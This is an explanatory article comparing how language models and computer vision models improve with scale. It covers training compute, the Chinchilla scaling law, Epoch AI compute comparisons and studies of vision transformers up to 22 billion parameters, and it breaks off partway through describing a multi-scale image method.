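# Scaling in Language and Vision: Why Language Models Pulled Ahead and What It Means for Specialised Vision Methods

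## What does it mean for a model to scale?

In machine learning, scaling means increasing a model's size, the data it trains on, or the computation used to train it. For some kinds of model, results improve so regularly with scale that researchers can predict them, and since about 2020 AI companies have used these predictions to decide how large a model to build and how long to train it. Language models, which learn from text, have gained enormously from scaling. Computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images, has also gained, but less, and less evenly. The difference matters to anyone who builds a method for a single visual task, such as judging distances in a photograph, because a large general model may eventually do that task better without being designed for it.

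### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those operations. Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind, has 280 billion parameters. During training, the network makes a prediction, and a formula turns the size of the mistake into a single number called the loss. An optimisation procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. This cycle repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times.

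A token is one unit of a model's input or output. In text it is a word or a piece of a word; in an image it is usually a small square patch, occasionally a single pixel. Training compute is the total arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in for every token. The other four are a rough count for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) gives 5.76 × 10²³.

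### How a language model learns, and how a transformer reads an image

A transformer language model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The training loss is the average of these losses over the text. Because the text already contains the correct answers, any text can be used for training without labelling.

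Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity by raising *e* to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this training stage, called pretraining, as training a compressor, because a good predictor of text can also store it in fewer bits. A second stage, which today relies heavily on reinforcement learning (training by reward), teaches the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not account for this second stage.

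*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied an almost unmodified transformer to images. The resulting model, the vision transformer (ViT), cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares P pixels wide, which gives HW/P² patches. A 512 × 512 image with 16-pixel patches becomes 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 tokens. Each patch is a list of 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed length. The network adds a second vector that marks the patch's position, since otherwise it could not tell the top left corner from the bottom right. It also adds one extra token to the sequence, whose final state represents the whole image, and a small classifier uses that state to predict a label.

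Using patches instead of pixels as tokens reduces the computation needed for attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. If each pixel of the same image were a token, there would be 262,144 tokens and about 65,000 times as many comparisons. Smaller patches preserve more detail but require more computation, because halving P quadruples the number of tokens.

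Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models mostly on images labelled with one correct category each, although other training signals are possible. The models came in three sizes, with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters.

### Visual tasks, and the models that do them

Vision researchers divide their subject into tasks, each with its own kind of output. Five of them come up constantly. Take a photograph of a street:

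| Task | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | one label for the whole image | "street", as opposed to "beach" |
| Detection | a box and a label for each object | a box round each of four parked cars |
| Segmentation | a label for every pixel | which pixels are road, pavement or car |
| Depth estimation | a distance for every pixel | the kerb at 2 metres, the church at 80 |
| Visual question answering (VQA) | an answer in words | "Is the traffic light red?" "Yes." |

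Segmentation and depth estimation are dense prediction tasks, which require an answer for every pixel. Researchers score classification and VQA by counting correct answers, detection and segmentation by how much the predicted region overlaps the true one, and depth estimation by the average error in distance. A model can classify an image correctly without locating an object's edges precisely, so progress on one of these tasks is weak evidence of progress on another.

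A specialised vision model is designed or trained for one visual task or a narrow family of them, such as turning photographs into distance maps. A general model learns from broad data and performs many tasks on instruction. In vision, the general model is usually a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, typically through a vision encoder that converts them into numerical features. Language processing has already moved from specialised to general models. *Lecture 20* of an MIT deep learning course (Isola, 2024) reproduces the opening of a paper that describes a time when sentiment analysis, parsing and dialogue each had special-purpose solutions.

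The line between specialist and general models is blurrier than their definitions suggest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their transformer on as many as 303 million images, then fine-tuned it by replacing its output layer and training it further on a small dataset for the task at hand. The finished model does one task, but nearly all of its training was broad. Many of today's specialists are built this way, so comparing a specialist with a general model often means comparing two systems that both contain a large pretrained encoder.

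### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or error from model size, data or compute. The standard one for language models, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in this form, is

L = e + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constant e, which is not the base of natural logarithms, is the error floor, or the loss that would remain however large N and D became. For text, it should correspond to the loss of an ideal predictor, which still could not be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the penalty for finite size, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. A and B set the scale of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.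 To find the five constants, researchers train many small models, record the loss of each, and choose the values that fit best. Others have fitted similar curves to image models and vision-language models.

An invented example with one penalty term makes the parts easier to see. Suppose that a model's error is

error = 0.05 + 0.40/N^0.25

with N in billions of parameters. At N = 1 the error is 0.45. At N = 16 the fourth root of N is 2, the penalty halves to 0.20, and the error is 0.25. At N = 256 the penalty halves again and the error is 0.15. The table sets beside it two variants, also invented, one with a larger exponent and one with a higher floor.

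| N (billions) | floor 0.05, exponent 0.25 | floor 0.05, exponent 0.5 | floor 0.15, exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

The exponent a determines how much larger a model must be to reduce the penalty by a given amount. Halving the penalty takes a model 2^(1/a) times larger, which is 16 times at an exponent of 0.25 and 4 times at 0.5. Isola writes that doubling any resource N multiplies the penalty by 2^(−a), which at 0.25 is a reduction of only 16 percent. With exponents this small, a modest gain can require ten times the parameters or data.

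The floor sets the error level at which progress stops. The higher floor in the last column does not change the size of each step, but at 256 billion parameters, scaling cannot remove 60 percent of the remaining error, compared with a third in the original example. The raw numbers also make the third model appear to scale worse, although its exponent is the same. With only a few data points, a high floor and a small exponent are hard to tell apart.

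Limits on task scores can have mundane causes. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and they cannot honestly go much above 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

### Dividing a budget between size and data

Since compute is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training means choosing the split that gives the lowest loss. In an influential 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to check this. In one of their three methods, they varied the model size within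 each of nine compute budgets, and the loss was always lowest at an intermediate size. They found that the best model size and the best amount of data grow in equal proportion as compute increases.

They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0, and did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests.

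With accurate constants, the formula shows why. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the published constants were off because the fitting software had stopped too early. The refit has a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, A = 482 with exponent 0.35, and B = 2,085 with exponent 0.37. Under the refit, Gopher's finite size adds about 0.05 to its predicted loss, and its short training adds about 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08. Chinchilla, the smaller model, therefore has the lower total, 1.97 against 2.00. The floor makes up most of both totals.

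The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that refitting with each version still gave about 20. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the better split of compute between parameters and training tokens was equivalent to having between 1.75 and 4 times as much compute, with the larger gain for larger models. The rule only minimises training loss for a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often deliberately go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that takes little compute to run.

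Such a formula may be unreliable outside the range of the fit. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the standard law errs by several percent when size and data are badly out of balance, because it treats the two penalties as independent. Raising N and D together lowers the loss by more than the separate terms predict. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found other curves that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Trying too few training configurations can also hide a scaling law. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found no law in small language models with four configurations at each size, but an accurate one with 256.

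### Why a smooth loss does not guarantee smooth gains

Few people care about loss itself. They care about accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, or some other task score, and these can improve at different rates from loss. Suppose a model's probability for the right option in a multiple-choice question rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Its loss on that answer nearly halves, but if it still gives 0.40 to a wrong option, it still answers wrongly and its accuracy doesn't change. Or suppose a task takes ten steps and every one must be right. As reliability per step goes from 80 to 90 to 95 percent, the success rate goes from 11 to 35 to 60 percent, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also points out that an average over many tokens or tasks can follow a smooth curve while some of the tasks stall and others get worse.

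Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 downstream tasks, the tasks people use a model for after pretraining. They checked whether the score on each task is linear in pretraining loss after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiation. Only 18 tasks (39 percent) fitted closely. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a steep climb. The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training corpus looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

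All 46 tasks came from a single earlier study, so the 39 percent is not a rate for tasks in general. Some of the irregularity also came from the experiments themselves. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared that study with another team's models and found that performance on one task rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean curve with the other team's models. Another task showed no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

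Later work has found more regular relationships under more controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in compute. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which used models of 14 to 600 million parameters, results on every task fell on a single curve that moved in one direction as loss improved. This is a weaker property than a straight line, because such a curve can stay flat over a long range and then jump, and the jump can't be predicted from the flat part. Whether loss predicts task performance seems to depend mainly on training data. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if their pretraining data is the same, whereas *Forecasting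 Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a case of models with nearly identical loss and quite different task scores.

All of this concerns pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training can change task scores substantially without extra pretraining compute. A newer model may therefore score better for reasons other than scale. Ivanov tried to measure this effect in models whose parameters anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among those that reason at length before answering, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast at a fixed pretraining perplexity as they did among the best such models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to leading companies' closed models.

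## How large is the gap between language and vision?

Training compute is the easiest measure to compare, because it is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) for both language and vision models. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, has estimated it for several hundred notable models, and by its estimates language had no lead before 2020. For more than a year from May 2018, the largest training run in either field was for an image classifier, a version of ResNeXt-101 that took 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Google's language model BERT-Large, from October 2018, took about a thirtieth of that.

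The two fields were still level at the end of 2019. Then language pulled away.

| Standalone vision model | FLOP | Language-based model | FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (Nov 2019) | 2.6 × 10²² | T5-11B (Oct 2019) | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| ViT-22B (Feb 2023) | 1.9 × 10²³ | PaLM (Apr 2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 13 |
| ViT-22B (Feb 2023) | 1.9 × 10²³ | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 110 |
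| Movie Gen Video (Oct 2024) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Dec 2023) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 31 |
| Movie Gen Video (Oct 2024) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 310 |

Noisy Student and ViT-22B classify images, and Meta's Movie Gen Video generates video. T5-11B and PaLM handle only text. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 4 are vision-language models.

The gap opened quickly. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, six months after Noisy Student, and trained it with 12 times as much compute. ViT-22B came out nearly three years later and still used less compute than GPT-3. The compute used in the largest standalone vision runs grew by about 1.8 times a year from Noisy Student to ViT-22B, compared with almost 7 times a year from T5-11B to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown by roughly 5 times a year since 2020.

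The ratios in the last two rows differ by a factor of ten because Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out ten months before Movie Gen Video and Grok 4 came out nine months after it. Adjusting both ratios for that growth rate of 5 times a year gives about 120 and 90. GPT-4 and ViT-22B, released a month apart, differ by a factor of 110. So from early 2023 to late 2024, the largest language-based runs used roughly 100 times as much compute as the largest standalone vision runs.

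Epoch's data since 2018 cover 1,801 language models and 536 vision models, but they are incomplete, and the compute figures are estimates. Google's Veo 3, one of the strongest video generators of 2025, is missing from the table, so the true gap for video may be smaller. The data also stop in September 2025. Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the largest runs behind 2026 models took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2.6 times Grok 4's figure, but this is an outsider's inference and no company has confirmed it.

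### Vision moved into the language models

According to Epoch, standalone vision models never caught up, and the largest models instead became multimodal, taking images as well as text. The five largest training runs in its table, from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 4, all produced models that accept images.

This makes the comparison in the table less meaningful from 2023 onwards. By then, the most heavily trained systems that could interpret a photograph were vision-language models, so in that sense vision has had access to the largest training runs ever carried out. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of that computation was used on images, and the share may be small. In *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by 21 vision researchers, Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University remarks that most multimodal models are really single-modality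 models to which developers later added other modalities. The paper also warns that it is hard to tell which of a multimodal model's abilities come from visual experience and which from the language model inside it.

Epoch's categories overlap for the same reason. Epoch lists LLaVA-OV-72B under vision with 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the figure for Movie Gen Video. But it lists the same figure under language for the model's language component, Qwen2-72B, so almost all of that compute went on text. Epoch puts OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, in a joint category, but counts Google's SigLIP, which learns in much the same way, as vision. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro under language, though the model also takes images.

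Epoch AI also classifies image generators separately from vision models. Google's Parti, which generates images from text descriptions, used 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP in June 2022, more than ViT-22B used eight months later. If Parti counts as a vision model, PaLM's lead falls from 13 times to 5 times and GPT-4's from 110 times to about 40 times. Language is ahead however the models are classified, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the classification.

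### Accuracy and breadth

Vision has used less compute than language but has still made good progress, if progress means accuracy on a fixed test. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one category label. Models normally train on about 1.28 million of them. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning era in vision, chose the right label about 63 percent of the time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) lists a later vision transformer, ViT-e, with an error rate 27.6 points lower, which puts its accuracy at about 91 percent. GPT-4.1 scores a similar 90.2 percent on the language benchmark MMLU. Models in both fields are now near the top of their best-known benchmarks, so these scores are little help in judging which field is ahead.

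Image generation has improved too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for December 2026, US adults recognise images from early versions of Midjourney as AI-generated about 71 percent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54 percent, which is close to chance.

Language gained most clearly in breadth, the number of tasks that one model can do. As of late 2026, the strongest language-based models write and test software, analyse documents and images, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Evaluators now test them on real jobs as well as exam questions. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work.

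Vision has no equivalent single model. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, another contributor to the white paper, says the field has built outstanding models for individual tasks but has never been unified the way language models unified language processing. He thinks this is changing. Veo 3, built to generate entertainment video, can also find edges, segment objects, sharpen blurred images and solve simple mazes, although nobody trained it for these tasks. Geirhos works for the company that makes Veo, and being able to do a task is a much weaker achievement than doing it as well as a specialised model. Still, GPT-3 was remarkable for the same kind of versatility without task-specific training in 2020, about five years before Veo 3.

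### Where vision's progress came from

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the improvement on ImageNet came from scale. They fitted a formula to more than a hundred image classifiers, with accuracy as the product of two fractions. One fraction rises with training compute, the other rises with the number of training images, and both rise with the calendar year. The year terms represent better algorithms, since they capture any improvement at fixed compute and data.

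Dividing the credit is hard because the inputs interact. For example, the gain from extra compute between AlexNet and a later model depends on whether the better algorithms are already in place. The analysis therefore changed compute, data and year one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averaged each input's gain across the orders. This average is called a Shapley value and comes from a method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

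Epoch AI, which published the work, summarised the split as about 45 percent compute, 45 percent algorithms and 10 percent data, but it varies a good deal with the pair of models compared. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network trained on the same images, algorithms account for 65 percent and data for none. Between ResNeXt-101 and ViT-e, algorithms account for 30 percent, compute for 42 and data for 28. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, though the estimate ranges widely, from 4 to 25 months.

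These figures are dated and cover only image classification. They still rule out a strong version of the claim that vision cannot scale, because more than half of a decade's progress on that task came from more compute and data.

### A stronger human baseline

Zhuang Liu of Princeton University suggests in the white paper that the gap may partly come from comparing machines with people. Human vision evolved over a very long time, and most people use it without effort. Language skill varies more between people and depends on culture and schooling, so machines can impress people more easily with language.

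Suppose one model goes from 60 to 90 percent on a language test where adults average 75, and another makes the same gain on a visual test where adults average 99. Only the language model now scores higher than the average adult.

The human baseline can distort judgements such as "better than a person" or "worse than a child", and a lot of public discussion of AI consists of such judgements. But the argument can't explain the compute gap, because nobody counts FLOP relative to humans, and it can't explain the difference in breadth. The baseline also doesn't affect accuracy on a fixed test, which is scored against an answer key, so ImageNet's remaining 9 percent error would be the same however well people could see.

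BabyVision is a set of 22 kinds of visual puzzle that small children can solve. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that people scored near 100 percent in all four categories and that the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored lower in each. Some of that gap exists because the designers looked for puzzles that people find trivial, whereas MMLU draws on academic subjects in which most adults would do badly. Models would presumably compare less well with people on a language test made only of things every three-year-old can do than they do on MMLU. But the best score on counting stacked blocks was 20.5 percent, which is low even without the human comparison. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are out of date, but they still suggest that the weakness was real and that the human baseline exaggerated it.

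### Was low investment a cause or a result?

The companies that used little compute for vision had more available. Google trained PaLM and ViT-22B within a year of each other and used 13 times as much compute for PaLM. Meta released the language model LLaMA-65B in February 2023, and two months later released Segment Anything, which outlines objects in photographs, and DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without labels. Each of the two vision models used roughly a seventieth of LLaMA's compute, and less than a third of what Noisy Student had used in 2019. The obvious explanation for these choices is that the developers expected less from scaling vision.

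Erdil and Besiroglu's formula supports that expectation, at least for ImageNet. For ViT-G/14, a 2021 Google model trained with 5.8 × 10²² FLOP on about 3 billion images, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 90.5 percent. It predicts that ten times the compute would add 0.4 points and ten times the images about one point, gains that very few people would pay for. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the estimate for data is shaky, because they had too few models to pin it down without extra assumptions. The formula also has no error floor, so if some ImageNet labels are wrong, the resulting errors would make extra data look less useful than it is.

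Small gains like these don't settle how large the gap is, though, because gains in language can look small too. Under the refitted scaling law from the previous section, ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between size and data, would lower its predicted loss from 1.97 to about 1.92, which looks no more exciting than a point on ImageNet. But loss on text is an average over nearly everything people write about, while a point on ImageNet means only slightly better labels for photographs. Scaling up next-word prediction had also produced GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. A company with spare computers in 2020 therefore had a good reason to use them for language, and no vision model had yet provided a comparable reason to use them for vision.

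Money also appears to have been a constraint in its own right. David Fouhey of New York University argues in the white paper that large amounts of data can solve more visual problems than researchers had expected. Ramanan attributes the continuing improvement of image and video generators to more data and scale, paid for by enormous industry investment. Movie Gen Video took about eight times the compute of ViT-22B, so companies did spend more on vision once they saw a product in it. But OpenAI discontinued Sora, one of the first serious video generators, and Ramanan gives the usual explanation that it was too expensive to run.

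Liu goes further and speculates that some kinds of visual intelligence may need 1,000 or even 10,000 times more effective compute and data processing than language pretraining did. This would be very hard to test. A thousand times GPT-3's compute is 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which only Grok 3 and Grok 4 have reached in Epoch's table. Ten thousand times GPT-3's compute is more than double Nesov's estimate for the largest runs of 2026. If Liu is right, disappointing results from a model the size of ViT-22B would be weak evidence about what vision could do at full scale.

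The order of events suggests that vision's poor returns from scaling came before its shortage of funding. Budgets for language and vision were equal in 2019, and investment in language grew after larger language models proved able to do a wider range of tasks. The shortage then probably reinforced itself, because standalone vision had little chance of producing a surprise like GPT-3 without large training runs, which were hard to justify without such a result. Epoch's table contains no model trained only on images or video with compute close to GPT-4's, so it is unknown how much of the present gap more money would have closed.

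## Do models trained only on images improve with scale?

Models trained only on images do improve with scale, following power laws much as language models do. But gains on ImageNet, the benchmark used in most of this research, had nearly stopped by 2023, and several experiments suggest that the number of parameters is often not what limits an image model. "Only on images" here means without text, so it includes models that learn from photographs with category labels as well as those that learn from photographs alone.

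### The first scaling laws for images

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on progressively larger subsets of a dataset. They searched for the best model size for each subset, because a model too small for its data could hide the benefit of more data. In all four fields, the error on unseen examples fell as a power of the amount of training data.

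The exponent for image classification was 0.31, so doubling the number of images removed about 19 percent of the errors. For language models that predict words it was 0.066, and doubling the text lowered the loss by only about 4 percent. This comparison makes progress in language look slower than it was, because loss on text has a high error floor and these curves had no separate term for it. The refitted Chinchilla law has such a term, and its data exponent is 0.37, close to the 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues found for the loss of their image classifiers.

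They also found that a classifier did little better than guessing with fewer than about 25 images per category. With more images, its error fell steadily over a long range, following a power law. They expected the error to eventually reach a floor, set partly by mislabelled examples, but none of their real tasks had reached it. Better architectures lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper.

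*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) extended the result to transformers that predict an image or video piece by piece, as a language model predicts words. Their loss followed a power law plus a constant. When the image models were trained to classify ImageNet photographs, their classification error kept falling smoothly with model size, even where the loss on generating images had levelled off. Larger models can therefore keep improving at another task even when their original loss is close to its floor.

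### Scaling vision transformers to two billion parameters

The standard study of scaling in image classifiers is *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2022), in which Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. The shortest runs took less than a day on one core of a TPU, Google's AI chip, and the longest took more than 10,000 core-days. The largest image collection was JFT-3B, a private Google dataset. Its labels cover about 30,000 categories, were assigned semi-automatically and contain many mistakes.

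"Scaling Vision Transformers" tested its models on ImageNet in two ways. The first fine-tuned the whole network on the full training set. The second froze the network and fitted a simple linear classifier on top, using only ten labelled photographs per category, less than 1 percent of ImageNet. The second test shows more directly what the network learned in pretraining. The largest model, ViT-G/14, reached 90.45 percent accuracy after fine-tuning, a record at the time, and 84.86 percent with ten examples per category. With a single example per category, it still reached 69.52 percent.

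Across the best runs at each level of compute, the error followed what the study calls a double-saturating power law:

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

For fine-tuning, the fit is E = 0.26(C + 0.01)^(−0.35) + 0.09, where E is the error rate and C is the compute in core-days. For ten examples per category, it is E = 0.63(C + 0.52)^(−0.32) + 0.12. These formulas give the following errors.

| Compute (core-days) | Error after fine-tuning | Error with ten examples per category |
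|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6% | 41.7% |
| 100 | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| unlimited | 9.0% | 12.0% |

The constant c is the error floor, which causes the saturation at the top end. At 10,000 core-days, the floor accounts for about 90 percent of the error after fine-tuning, so ten times more compute would reduce the error by only half a percentage point. Zhai and colleagues think this reflects a limit of ImageNet itself. For instance, some of its photographs contain several objects but have only one label, and no classifier can reliably guess which object the labeller had in mind.

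The constant d makes the error rate saturate at low compute. A plain power law predicts that error grows without limit as compute approaches zero, but a real error rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and even a program that always guesses the most common category is sometimes right. Adding d to the compute flattens the curve for tiny models and makes no practical difference for large ones.

Scaling one factor alone, such as dataset size, soon stopped helping. The smallest model gained nothing from larger datasets. The ten-example error of ViT-L/16, a mid-sized model, never fell below 27 percent on 30 million images, but reached 19 percent on larger datasets. The largest models were still improving between 1 billion and 3 billion images. Larger models also learned more from each image. In the ten-example test, the smallest model had to process nearly 100 times as many images as ViT-L/16 to match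 it.

Recent work with unlabelled images shows that large models depend heavily on data. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) trained encoders on only the standard ImageNet training photographs. A model with about a billion parameters classified images no better than models with about 300 million. It was also no better at finding matching parts of objects in two different pictures, even after three times as many training steps. Repeating images helps less than adding new ones, and *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) fits the two effects separately on seven collections that range from satellite pictures to driving footage.

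### What 22 billion parameters added

Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained a network of the same kind as ViT-G, but nearly 12 times larger, on about 4 billion labelled images. At around 8 billion parameters, some values in the attention operation grew so large that training broke down, and the team had to normalise them to scale further.

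The fairest comparison for ViT-22B is with ViT-e, a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on the same images. ViT-22B has 5.5 times as many parameters. In the table below, both networks are frozen, and only a small component on top is trained for each task.

| Test | ViT-e | ViT-22B | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 89.26% | 89.51% | 2% |
| ImageNet-A (deliberately difficult photographs), accuracy | 81.56% | 83.80% | 12% |
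| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and places), accuracy | 71.54% | 74.30% | 10% |
| Depth in driving scenes, average relative error | 0.112 | 0.095 | 15% |
| Kinetics-400 (actions in video), accuracy | 86.5% | 88.0% | 11% |
| Moments in Time (events in video), accuracy | 43.6% | 44.9% | 2% |

ImageNet accuracy levelled off at 4 billion parameters, but larger models kept improving at depth estimation and on harder photographs. These gains were small for the increase in size. If depth error kept falling at this rate with the same images, halving it would take a model more than a thousand times larger.

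The larger model did not do better on every harder test. On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the two models scored within a tenth of a point of each other. In segmentation, ViT-22B beat the smaller ViT-G by 2.3 points with only a sixteenth of the labelled training pictures, but their scores converged as the number of pictures grew, so the extra size mainly made up for a shortage of labels.

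ViT-22B's size, or something that came with it, also changed how it recognised objects. When a picture combines the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, people go by the outline 96 percent of the time, while most vision models do so 20 to 30 percent of the time. One version of ViT-22B did so 87 percent of the time, the highest figure recorded for a model at the time.

### Image models that learn from captions

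CLIP models are not trained only on images, since they also learn from captions, but their image half is an ordinary vision transformer. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2023), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained CLIP models of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion captioned images from the public LAION collection. They tested the models "zero-shot", which means that each model chose the category whose written description best matched the picture, without any training on ImageNet.

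The best model reached 78.0 percent on ImageNet. The error fell with compute as a power law with an exponent of 0.11, so ten times the compute removed about 22 percent of the errors. OpenAI's original CLIP models, which were trained on a private collection, had an exponent of 0.16, so ten times the compute removed about 31 percent. These fits have no floor term, so their exponents are not comparable with the 0.35 in *Scaling Vision Transformers*.

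The order reversed on retrieval, the task of finding the picture that goes with a caption. On one such test, the exponent was 0.19 for the LAION models and 0.10 for OpenAI's. Cherti and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because both groups used the same architectures and closely matched training methods, and they checked that their larger batches of images changed results by no more than about half a point. The exact figures are uncertain because the OpenAI curves rest on only three models, but the reversal is hard to reconcile with any single scaling exponent for vision.

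### Fewer parameters for the same compute

Bigger models usually also get more training compute, so gains from compute are easily mistaken for gains from size. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) separated the two by looking for the shape of vision transformer that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. Shape here means the width (the length of the vector that represents each patch), the depth (the number of layers) and the size of the hidden layer inside each block. The paper varied these one at a time, fitted a scaling law to each, and used the fits to predict the best combination.

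With ten times the compute, the best image model had only about 2.5 times as many parameters. For language models, the rule that size and data should grow in equal proportion gives about 3.2 times as many. So a larger share of any extra compute should go to longer training for an image classifier than for a language model.

The resulting model, SoViT-400m, has 428 million parameters and reached 90.3 percent on ImageNet after fine-tuning. ViT-g, with 1,011 million parameters, reached 90.2 percent, and ViT-G, with 1,882 million, reached 90.4 percent. SoViT-400m used as much pretraining compute as ViT-g because it saw 40 billion examples, compared with 16 billion for ViT-g. At the resolution used in this test, it needs less than half as much computation per image as ViT-g.

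The researchers had tuned SoViT's shape for ImageNet, and it did less well on other tasks. In panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects, SoViT scored 43.7, ViT-g 44.8 and the much smaller ViT-L/16 43.5. SoViT also trailed ViT-g by one to two points on two tests of visual question answering. SoViT's 428 million parameters were enough for classifying photographs but apparently too few, or badly arranged, for tasks that depend on spatial detail.

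### Running a small model at several scales

A developer can also keep the model small and enlarge the picture. Shi, Wu and colleagues, in *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?*, published in 2024, tested this with a method that needs no new training of the network:

1. Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels and make an enlarged copy of 448 × 448.
2. Cut the copy into four tiles of 224 × 224, the size that the network saw in pretraining.
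3. Run the same frozen network on the original image and on each tile separately.
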